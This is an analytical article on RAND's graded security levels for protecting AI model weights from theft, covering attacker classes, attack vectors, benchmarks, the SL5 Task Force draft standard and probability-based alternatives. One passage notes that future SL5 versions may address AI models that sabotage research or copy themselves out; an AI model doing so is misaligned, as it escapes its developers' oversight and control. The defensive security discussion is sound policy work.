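# Criticisms and limits of graded security levels for AI models

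## The five-level scale and how it was built

Security levels for AI models grade a developer's protection by the strongest kind of attacker it could probably stop from stealing a model. A company at the lowest level can expect to stop hobbyists, while one at the highest might stop the intelligence service of a major power. The best known scale has five levels, from SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for the companies that build the most capable models and the policymakers who deal with them. RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organization, published the paper and employed five of its six authors. The sixth, Dan Lahav, was from the security company Pattern Labs.

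### What the levels protect

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over a huge body of text until the model predicts well, and the finished weights hold whatever the model has learned. By 2024 the files for leading models ran to terabytes. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

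A thief who copies the file avoids that expense. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a stolen weight file as a capability that an adversary can immediately deploy, and can also retrain, without further research.

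The developer loses control of the model as well as money. Customers normally reach a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers. The developer can therefore log or block any request, or suspend the account behind it. None of these controls apply to someone who runs a copy on other machines. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, similarly said that misuse is harder to monitor when anyone may download a model's weights than when users have only an API or a web page. The developer also cannot recall a copy once it has spread. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

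Weights are also easier to guard than most related information. An engineer can memorize the essentials of an architecture, and many staff need to know them. Many people use the model every day, but few need to read the full weight file, so a company can put the file behind an interface that lets people run the model without copying it.

In the report, Nevo and colleagues aimed to give developers and policymakers a shared understanding of how particular security measures translate into actual security. They covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and only steps that AI companies could take themselves. They left out tampering with a model, abuse of its legitimate interface, and the protection of training data and source code, though they acknowledged that these matter too. They also took no position on which models deserve protection, though a developer gains nothing by guarding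 weights it has already published.

### Five classes of attacking operation

Nevo and colleagues began building the scale by sorting attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money, infrastructure and access available to the attackers.

| Class | People | Time and budget | Starting position | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
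| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months, up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, significant access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
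| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State resources, with infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states prioritize most |

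The figures are rough upper limits. An operation belongs to a class if it is comparable to the one described or somewhat weaker, and each class includes the capacities of every class below it. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND treats the classes as thresholds along a continuum. If a class's title conflicts with its description, the description takes precedence.

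The classes sort operations, so one attacker can appear in several classes. A skilled criminal group runs an OC2 operation when it scans the internet for easy victims and an OC3 operation when it spends months on a single company. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only a handful of efforts.

OC3 is the most varied class, since it includes both crime syndicates and insiders. A disgruntled researcher, for example, has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but already works inside the building. Nevo and colleagues group them together because a robust defense against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

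### Five levels

Each security level answers to the operational class with the same number:

- SL1: a system that can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- SL2: a system that can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2).
- SL3: a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
- SL4: a system that can likely thwart most of the routine operations that leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies run (OC4).
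- SL5: a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority (OC5).

The definitions of SL1 to SL4 require that the attack will likely fail, while the definition of SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system is protected. The word "most" at SL2, SL4 and SL5 also allows some operations to succeed, and none of the definitions attaches a percentage to "likely."

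Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later called the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a parallel scale for unpublished AI techniques.

### From attack methods to scores

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts to decide what each level requires in practice. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior information security staff. Six came from national security agencies, six came from the wider security industry, and two were specialists in insider threats. The other four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. The team also read academic papers, government guidance, commercial security reports and press accounts of past breaches.

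From this material they drew up a list of 38 attack vectors. An attack vector is one distinct technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights, and a real theft would usually chain several together. The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code (4 vectors)
- compromising existing credentials (4)
- undermining the access control system (4)
- bypassing the main security system altogether (3)
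- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers (5)
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
- unauthorized physical access (7)
- supply chain attacks (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion (5)

The team normally included a technique if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. They also included a technique if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. They left out methods that are rarely part of a weight theft, such as poisoning a model's training data.

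The next step was to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each class of operation was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. With 38 vectors and five classes, the table holds 190 scores.

The team first asked the experts for estimates, then showed them tentative scores and invited corrections, and then held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Because some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, the published figures represent what RAND describes as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not arithmetic means. The team set aside an expert's view that an attack was infeasible for a class of attackers if that class had already carried it out several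 times.

Reading a score correctly takes some care, because RAND fixed several conditions in advance:

- The score describes a single operation against a single target. Repeated attempts raise the odds: if three independent operations each have a 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.
- The target is an average technology company with roughly SL1 defenses. A score is therefore no forecast for a company that has already reached SL3 or SL4. The exception is a vector aimed at a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, where the experts assumed that the defense was in place.
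- Success means real progress toward the weights, which may fall well short of having them. Breaking into a random office laptop with no useful permissions does not count. Breaking into one that opens the way to the next step does.
- The estimate combines three things: whether the weakness exists at the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of trying.
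- In a mixed class the score belongs to whichever member is best at the attack in question.

The scores describe feasibility in 2024. An asterisk marks seven vectors, including all five AI-specific ones, as ones whose nature could change very rapidly. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state-level classes. They disagreed little about ordinary hacking but a great deal about physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence.

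### From scores to security measures

Each vector has a score for each class of attackers, OC1 to OC5. A measure that counters the vector enters at the level matching the lowest class that scores above 1.

When applied to the scores Nevo and colleagues published, the rule adds ten vectors at SL1, including social engineering (tricking staff) and attacks on software that hasn't been updated. It adds five more at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and only one, military takeover of the facility, at SL5.

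After applying the rule, the team revised the lists of measures over several rounds with the experts to account for how measures interact and the need for a second barrier if the first fails. For example, the number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and no single vector's score determines those numbers. The rule adds only one new vector at SL5, so most differences between the SL4 and SL5 lists, including stronger versions of measures from lower levels, must come from expert judgment in these revisions.

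RAND's vector "bribes and cooperation" illustrates the procedure. It covers anyone whom an adversary pays or persuades to help, even if that person doesn't know what is going on. An agent can pose as someone else, invent a cause that suits the employee's convictions, or offer money for trying a demonstration product. The vector easily met the test of real-world use. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 over military information passed to China for bribes.

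Experts scored bribery at 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 for OC1 through OC5. An amateur with $1,000 (OC1) or a lone professional with $10,000 (OC2) has at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding through bribery, while a crime syndicate with $1 million (OC3) has a 60 to 80 percent chance. Countermeasures start at SL3 because OC3 is the first to score above 1. The threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

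At SL3 the company runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It trains staff to report suspicious behavior. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and no more than 20 people may copy the weights.

Other SL3 measures limit what a bribed employee could take. One option is to let researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but cap how much data the server sends out. RAND gives the example of a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take more than 280 years to copy out. RAND advises planning for a much smaller file, because a compressed or partial copy may still work well. Even a tenth of the file would take 28 years.

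The defenses against bribery get stricter at each higher level. SL4 adds a more advanced insider threat program and occasional tests of employees' integrity, and at SL5 nobody can access the stored weights without supervision.

The scores for side-channel attacks, in which a spy reads secrets from a machine's electrical emissions, sound or power use, follow a different pattern. They are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for SL1 through SL5, so protection against these attacks begins at SL4.

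### Goals and benchmarks

The procedure gives each level a goal and a benchmark, which people easily confuse. The goal is that the system can likely thwart a certain class of operation. The benchmark is a list of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for meeting that goal. The SL3 goal mentions syndicates and insiders but prescribes no technology. The SL3 benchmark includes the screening, approvals and restricted interfaces just described, along with dozens of other items, such as hourly patrols for intruders and deadlines for installing software updates.

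Each level's benchmark includes all the measures of the levels below it. To protect stored weights, for example, a company at SL1 encrypts them as best it can and logs who opens them. SL2 confines them to servers, with no copies on laptops, and SL3 to a small number of centrally managed locations. SL4 adds hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. SL5 keeps all copies except those in production use on a network with no connection to the outside world.

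A company could install everything on the SL3 list and still fall short of SL3 protection if it had forgotten a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine, because a thief could steal that copy without facing the other defenses. Another company could depart from the list and reach SL3 protection by other means. RAND allowed for both possibilities. It described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime," expected to correct them over time, and wanted security teams to use them as a guide to their own decisions.

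People who worked on the report have kept the distinction between a security level and the benchmark for reaching it. Nevo's policy essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* refers separately to security thresholds and to benchmarks for achieving them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the company Lahav now heads, describes the benchmarks as "preliminary" systems that "roughly achieve" each level. A statement that a developer "is at SL3" may therefore mean either that it would probably defeat an attack by a crime syndicate or that it has put a certain list of measures in place.

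The gap between goal and benchmark was widest at SL5. RAND defined the goal in 2024 but stated that nobody could yet achieve the level, because several of the listed measures still needed development. One of these was a specialized hardware module that would run a model for outside users while keeping its weights sealed inside.

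## The case for levels as a shared vocabulary and planning target

RAND argues for levels on the grounds that the theft of a model could harm people outside the company that developed it. A security team normally forms its own view of likely attackers and keeps much of that view private, because the details would help those attackers. That suits a company that risks only its own money, but when other people could be harmed, one team's unusual idea of the danger affects them too, and officials need some way to question it. RAND therefore called for a "shared language between AI developers and policymakers," in which both sides mean the same thing by a threat and by a degree of protection.

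### Fixed levels or flexible frameworks

General security frameworks have dropped predefined levels and instead let each organization set its own requirements. The best known is the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organizations of any kind can use to manage their cyber risk. RAND grants that frameworks without levels are easy to tailor, but warns that organizations using them can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker.

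Suppose two AI developers want to be safe from organized crime. One decides that it needs hardware login keys and frequent software updates. The other adds background checks and an interface that stops its own staff from copying the weights. Both can truthfully report that they follow a flexible framework, but an outsider would learn little from either report. On RAND's scale, the first company's measures are close to the SL2 benchmark and the second's are closer to SL3, so an outsider can see the difference immediately.

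RAND names three narrower standards that do specify concrete requirements: ISA/IEC 62443 for industrial control systems, FIPS 140-3 for cryptographic modules (the components that encrypt data), and SLSA, which grades how well software producers guard their supply chain. These standards can be specific because the systems each one covers are similar. RAND places its own benchmarks nearer to this group and borrows from such schemes. For example, the SL4 benchmark requires SLSA Level 3 for all software. Each level from SL1 to SL4 also requires a higher stage of a US government maturity model for "zero trust," an approach in which a network checks every request, even from machines already inside it.

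The comparison with cryptographic modules supports RAND only up to a point. A module has a clear boundary and a laboratory can test it, whereas RAND's benchmarks apply to a whole organization. They have to cover training, research, internal use, public access through an API and copies of the model that run on customers' premises, as well as visitors, suppliers and investors. Leading AI developers probably resemble one another more than they resemble a hospital or a bank, so a common list of benchmarks is reasonable, but it cannot be as exact as a list for one component.

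RAND acknowledges that an organization can follow every instruction in an overly flexible framework and remain insecure, and that an overly prescriptive framework may lead it to focus on the list and neglect its own needs.

The second danger is practical, because parts of the list settle questions on which RAND's experts disagreed. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The experts also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave a system that holds weights. Some considered these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

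Agreement also weakened toward the top of the scale. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, the levels meant for the most dangerous attackers, they disagreed about what kind of protection would be enough. Across the scale, they found it easier to agree on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which ones provided the most protection.

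### What the authors disclaim

RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that they "should inform security teams' decisions rather than supersede them." It calls the levels only a rough tool for relating security measures to results.

RAND is most confident about using the levels to diagnose weak security. A company that consistently falls short of a benchmark, and hasn't met the same goal another way, may well be vulnerable to the corresponding class of attacker. Meeting every benchmark is weaker evidence that a company is secure, because one overlooked gap can still allow a theft.

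In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues called their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive." It describes what a company would probably need to do if it wanted to protect a certain asset against a certain attacker. Whether the company should want that protection is a separate decision. They don't rank the measures within a level, because priorities depend on circumstances, and they ask readers to treat the framework as a starting point.

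The conditional form lets a company choose different levels for different assets. In one example, a developer aims for WSL4 for its weights but stays at ISL2 for its unpublished techniques, because it considers the weights the more likely target. An official who knows the scale could understand that strategy from one sentence and ask whether the weights really are the more likely target.

RAND declined to call its benchmarks a standard in the 2024 report, but it was less careful in *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with Nevo. The interview introduces his work on model weights as having "set a standard for security now used in many frontier AI labs," though "standard" may only mean an example that others follow.

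### Why a target helps years in advance

The second argument for levels is about planning. A company can install a software update in days, but it can't easily add shielding to a finished data center, and it can't add a security feature to an existing chip.

RAND generally advises companies to carry out one level properly before spending on the next, because costs rise steeply. But it advises a company that must climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures from the higher levels right away, alongside the easier work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list physical infrastructure, personnel security programs and supply chain checks among these slow measures. They advise any organization that might one day need ISL4 or ISL5 to plan for them now, even if it won't finish them for years.

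A named level helps because it specifies the attacker to defend against. A requirement to withstand 1,000 specialists with a billion dollars and the help of a state leads to decisions about walls, chips, suppliers and hiring, whereas an instruction to "improve security" is too vague to design from.

Nevo bases a national program on this idea in an essay proposing a "sprint" to SL5, published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. He argues that companies won't reach SL5 alone, for two reasons. First, they bear only part of the harm from weak security. If a foreign state hides a flaw in a model to exploit in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer. Second, a company that invests heavily in security will fall behind rivals that don't.

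The levels also let Nevo criticize Google DeepMind's plans precisely. When he wrote, the company planned to raise security only to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. At that level, crime syndicates and insiders would remain a threat.

Nevo asks the US government to develop the means to raise protection quickly, up to SL5, without committing now to use them. He calls this optionality. Two White House bodies, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, would coordinate the effort over two to three years, covering software, hardware, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. Among other things, agencies would release some of the government's tamper-resistance technology to chip designers, develop screening for AI staff (which may require changes to employment law) and map the supply chain for AI hardware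 down to individual components.

The facility plan has three steps:

1. Government departments study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether they could convert an existing site.
2. They build small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. These would test the technology and could also serve as emergency shelter for a model that turns out to need protection after training.
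3. The government and industry jointly build full-scale facilities at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories.

Nevo argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress. This is persuasive for research, studies and pilots, which cost relatively little and leave later decisions open. A building program costing tens of billions is harder to describe as an option. Doing the study and pilots first partly answers this worry, because they could expose a bad target before most of the money is spent. Since then, RAND has given the US government and leading developers recommendations for data centers meant to resist even the most capable states, although some experts doubt that any system could.

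### The SL5 Task Force and its draft standard

A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, has tried to turn the top level into engineering requirements. It began in March 2025 and brings together security staff from AI developers, government specialists, chip providers and data center operators. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the US nonprofit that hosted the group, predicts that on the current path AI will probably automate much of AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to.

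*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) first appeared as a draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls. A control is a single requirement, and an overlay reprints the catalog's text and adds whatever a particular setting demands. For example, one existing control requires two people to approve sensitive actions, but lets each organization choose which actions count. The SL5 overlay directs organizations to focus on protected models and encryption keys. For any operation on weights, it also requires one of the two people to hold the highest of five private clearance grades.

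The draft takes this form because high-security organizations already use the catalog, can easily adopt additions to it, and can see exactly what SL5 changes. It contains 43 controls in ten families. Nearly half are in two families, communications protection (eleven) and supply chain risk (nine).

The draft is deliberately partial, since it starts with whatever takes longest to prepare:

- **Buildings.** Rooms that hold protected information follow parts of the construction rules that US intelligence agencies use for their own most sensitive material. They need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio emissions, and entrances with interlocking doors.
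- **Chips.** AI processors must be able to keep their memory hidden from the computer that hosts them and refuse unauthorized code. Buyers have to ask for these features while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.
- **Staff.** Every position receives one of the five clearance grades, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each step. Only holders of the top grade may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times.
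- **Networks.** The SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. Within it, weights stay in separate enclaves, each in a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

The last requirement shows how a standard can settle a dispute that a vocabulary could leave open. RAND's experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data, but Thiergart and colleagues make such a limit the barrier that must hold even if all detection fails. The draft acknowledges that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open problem and invite solutions.

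The SL5 draft also acknowledges other gaps. It is unclear whether private background checks are good enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. The draft doesn't yet set the data limit or specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Suitable chips may not arrive in time. Later versions will explain how SL5 relates to the Defense Department's requirements for secret information, and will probably address AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out. The draft also doesn't explain how a developer would serve customers with a protected model, because the public can't reach any part of the SL5 network.

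The schedule is also tight. The main intended user is a developer close to fully automating AI research, and the draft cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. If that forecast is right, SL5 might not be available until after the Task Force most wants it.

### Which uses need a level that someone can verify

A rough ordering of security levels is enough for discussion. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the Task Force, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal estimate, since no company had published the information. An error of half a level would have done little to weaken Thiergart's argument that nobody was on course for SL5.

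Planning requires more detail, but it still doesn't require an auditor. A chip designer has to know what the host computer must not read, and a builder has to know how thick the shielding should be. A certificate wouldn't stop a developer from overspending on a target that is too strict, or from choosing one that is too lax and discovering the gap when repairs are expensive. Planning also doesn't require all five levels, since the Task Force uses only the top one.

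Verification becomes essential when someone else relies on the label. Thiergart suggested giving cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a certain security level. Companies would profit from claiming the level, so the official granting the benefit would have to know whether the claim was true. A promise to reach SL3 before releasing a model raises the same problem, as does the Task Force's aim of activating SL5 within six months, because someone has to decide when activation is complete.

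Other industries show what it takes to make such claims dependable. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven US programs that enforce security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a program needs four elements: an institution with authority and expertise, a set of requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Programs with a weak element had lower compliance and more frequent security gaps.

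RAND's 2024 benchmarks offer, at most, raw material for the requirements. The SL5 draft goes further by stating requirements that an auditor could check one by one and by including some verification. Developers must test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery and run exercises to see whether data can escape. The devices that encrypt traffic between sites need formal validation under FIPS 140-3, at Level 3 or above. The draft also names an authority to accredit the secure facilities, which is a familiar part of certification schemes.

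But that authority is the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The draft also has no penalties, and no outside institution backs it.

An industry-run scheme could fill some of these gaps. In Mitch and colleagues' version, a developer would submit a self-assessment, undergo a third-party audit and then face a review committee. A public registry would list the companies that pass, and those that later fell short could lose their certification. Mitch and colleagues still rate the security of this option only medium-low, because a voluntary scheme may weaken its standards to attract members. They expect government-enforced rules to provide the most security but also to burden the industry most.

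Self-certification is a particular concern because the draft leaves so many values for companies to set. The developer decides which of its models need SL5 protection, how fast data may leave an enclave and how often to test for leaks. Two developers could each satisfy all 43 controls with very different limits. This would bring back the problem that RAND saw in flexible frameworks, even though both developers would claim the same level. Some freedom is unavoidable because a sensible data limit depends on the size of the model, but outsiders would need to see the chosen values for the label to mean much.

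The Task Force's SL5 also covers more than RAND's did in 2024. RAND's concerned only the theft of weights, while the Task Force's covers both theft and sabotage and extends to research, software and data. A company could therefore meet RAND's goal and fail the Task Force's standard, and readers could not tell from a certificate marked only "SL5" which of the two it had met.

Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and the credentials of real insiders, and that developers be required to fix critical weaknesses quickly. These exercises would directly test whether a system meets a level's security goal, whereas an audit checks whether the developer has taken the listed measures. A successful attack would be strong evidence against a claim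 to SL5, but four failed attacks a year would be much weaker evidence for it, because SL5 requires withstanding most of the top-priority operations that the most capable states could mount.

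## The case for measuring protection as a probability or a cost

One objection to graded security levels is false precision, because nobody has measured the quantity that the scale from 1 to 5 appears to represent. RAND uses "likely" and "most" without giving figures. Even if intelligence agencies attacked an AI company every quarter, as Nevo proposes, and failed for a year, officials would still need to know how rarely a protected system may fail. Protection could instead be measured as the chance of theft per year, the price of a successful attack, or the time a thief would need to copy the weights.

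### What repeated attempts do to "likely"

A company that stops nine out of ten attempts to steal its model weights may still lose them within the year, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that one operation succeeds | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
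| 0.1 | 65% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% |

RAND acknowledges this effect, but the definition of SL4 doesn't apply it to RAND's estimate that each top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A press report that RAND cites counted 231 offensive cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011. To keep the yearly chance of theft below 10 percent against 100 independent OC4 operations, a company would have to limit each operation's chance of success to about one in a thousand. The word "most" in the definition allows far more risk than that, since a company that stopped 51 of 100 operations would meet it despite 49 thefts.

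A state spreads its operations over many targets, so a single AI company would face only some of the hundred. The assumption that attempts are independent matters more. Suppose a 10 percent chance means that one company in ten has a hole that any competent team would find. The first attempt on a company would then have the same result as every later one, so the chance of theft stays at 10 percent however often attackers try. Real cases probably lie in between, and both sides learn from failed attempts. A 10 percent chance per operation could therefore mean a 10 percent chance of theft after ten attempts, 65 percent if the attempts are independent, or more if attackers learn faster than defenders.

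RAND's "likely" leaves open both the period and the number of attempts. Anyone who wrote a numerical definition would at least have to specify both, though that would not settle the question by itself.

### Two, four and eight layers

The benchmarks include some exact figures, such as the number of independent security layers, which is two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The doubling suggests a probability calculation. If each layer independently failed against 30 percent of attacks, 9 percent of attacks would get through every layer at SL3, 0.8 percent at SL4 and less than 0.01 percent at SL5.

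RAND's detailed description of the benchmarks, in Appendix B, has no such calculation and explains the counts in words. Two layers protect against attackers who occasionally have a zero-day (a software flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about) or a novel method. Four are for attackers with many zero-days and other advantages, and eight are for those who can produce zero-days and surprises "at a high pace." This reasoning supports more layers at each level, but it would support three, five and seven as well as it supports two, four and eight.

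RAND also calls a layer "independent" if the security team believes it would hold even after every other layer had completely failed. Testers examine each layer separately, and they count the failure of one as a failure of the whole system's security. This rule is demanding, but it doesn't make failures statistically independent. Eight layers might all depend on chips from one manufacturer or on the honesty of one administrator. If such a shared weakness had a 1 percent chance of defeating every layer at once, the chance of total failure would be at least 1 percent, however many layers the company had.

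### What research on risk matrices adds

Researchers have studied similar problems in risk matrices, the tables organizations use to prioritize hazards by frequency and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined their mathematical properties and found that they have poor resolution, that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, that they can't guide spending well, and that different users may rate the same risk in opposite ways. Only some of this criticism applies to RAND's levels, because they grade protection but not severity.

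Cox's criticism that risk matrices have poor resolution also applies to RAND's feasibility scores. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10 percent), and that it can give identical ratings to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. RAND's lowest feasibility score, 1, covers every chance of success from zero to 20 percent. A hobbyist's attempt to take over a data center by military force therefore gets the same score as an attack that works 19 percent of the time. Over ten independent attempts, the second attack would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

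The compression affects the benchmarks, because a vector needs countermeasures only at levels where its score exceeds 1, and a score of 1 covers both attacks that are nearly impossible and attacks that succeed one time in six. Eight vectors that RAND considers feasible for states but not for OC1 to OC3 therefore need no dedicated defense at SL3. If each gave an OC3 attacker a 10 percent chance, and the chances were independent, the attacker would succeed with at least one of them 57 percent of the time. The true figure may be far lower, because criminals lack a state's resources, success with a vector is only one step toward the weights, and other measures on the SL3 list may block some of these routes.

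The attacker classes are also unevenly spaced, with budget ceilings that rise by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100. An operation that costs $20,000 and one that costs $900,000 can both belong to OC3, so a company that could stop only the cheaper one would get no credit for doing so. RAND says its classes divide a continuum and are "not step changes between completely distinct groups," which is a fair defense of drawing lines somewhere. A scale that only ranks things doesn't need equal steps, but its levels can't be used for arithmetic. For example, a move from SL2 to SL3 isn't necessarily the same amount of progress as a move from SL3 to SL4.

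Cox's most damaging result is that risk matrices can rank hazards in the wrong order. This problem mostly doesn't carry over to graded security levels, because it arises from combining two ratings. Suppose a matrix labels a yearly chance above 10 percent "frequent" and a loss above $10 million "major." A hazard with an 11 percent chance of an $11 million loss gets the top rating on both counts, although its expected loss is only about $1.2 million a year. A hazard with a 9 percent chance of a $500 million loss gets a lower frequency rating and a lower overall priority, although its expected loss is $45 million a year. Cox showed that when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

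RAND's levels could have this defect if an official put them in a table against grades of how dangerous a model is and read an overall risk from each cell. Company safety policies already match a model's capabilities to security requirements. This is safer because it sets minimum security for each kind of model and doesn't rank one combination against another.

Cox's point about spending partly applies to AI security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice of level to each organization's own cost-benefit analysis. That analysis requires an estimate of how much a measure lowers the chance of theft, but the levels only rank protection. They indicate that SL4 protects better than SL3, but not by how much.

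Ambiguity is a smaller problem for the feasibility scores than for the levels. RAND fixed the scores' conditions in advance, so they are coarse probabilities that an analyst can calculate with. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends a similar method for security in general, using a tool called RISKEE that puts quantities on an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps and alternatives that lead to it. If a theft needs three independent steps, each with a 40 to 60 percent chance of success (RAND's score of 3), the theft succeeds between 6 and 22 percent of the time. RAND didn't combine its scores this way to assess the levels, and because the scores assume SL1 defenses, nobody can multiply them to find how often a company at SL3 or SL4 would lose its weights.

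### A yearly probability of theft

The most direct replacement for "likely" is the chance that someone steals the weights in a given year. Many companies already estimate security risks this way with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). An analyst estimates how many attacks to expect in a year and what share will succeed, which together give the frequency of losses, and then estimates the size of each loss. Each estimate is a range, and a computer samples from these ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

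A probability estimate helps a company decide how much to spend on security. If a theft would cost the company $200 million and has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $10 million a year. A measure that halves the chance is worth up to $5 million a year to the company. It may be worth much more to everyone else, because the company's figure leaves out harm to outsiders. That omission was RAND's reason for wanting a public scale.

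A graded scale can also carry probabilities. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point to Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers use for equipment that must act in an emergency, such as an automatic shutdown system. Each of the four levels has a permitted range for the chance that the equipment fails when needed:

| Safety Integrity Level | Chance of failure when needed |
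|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Each step between safety integrity levels (SILs) changes the probability of failure by a factor of ten, so readers can calculate what a level implies. A defense in the SIL 3 range would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attacks, while one in the SIL 1 range would have at least a 63 percent chance.

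Khlaaf and Myers West criticize AI companies' safety frameworks and the military use of AI, not RAND's levels. They object that companies promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what chance of one they would accept. They argue that democratic institutions should set that threshold and that technical experts should only supply the estimates. Their model is the early nuclear industry, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the ordinary risks people accept in daily life.

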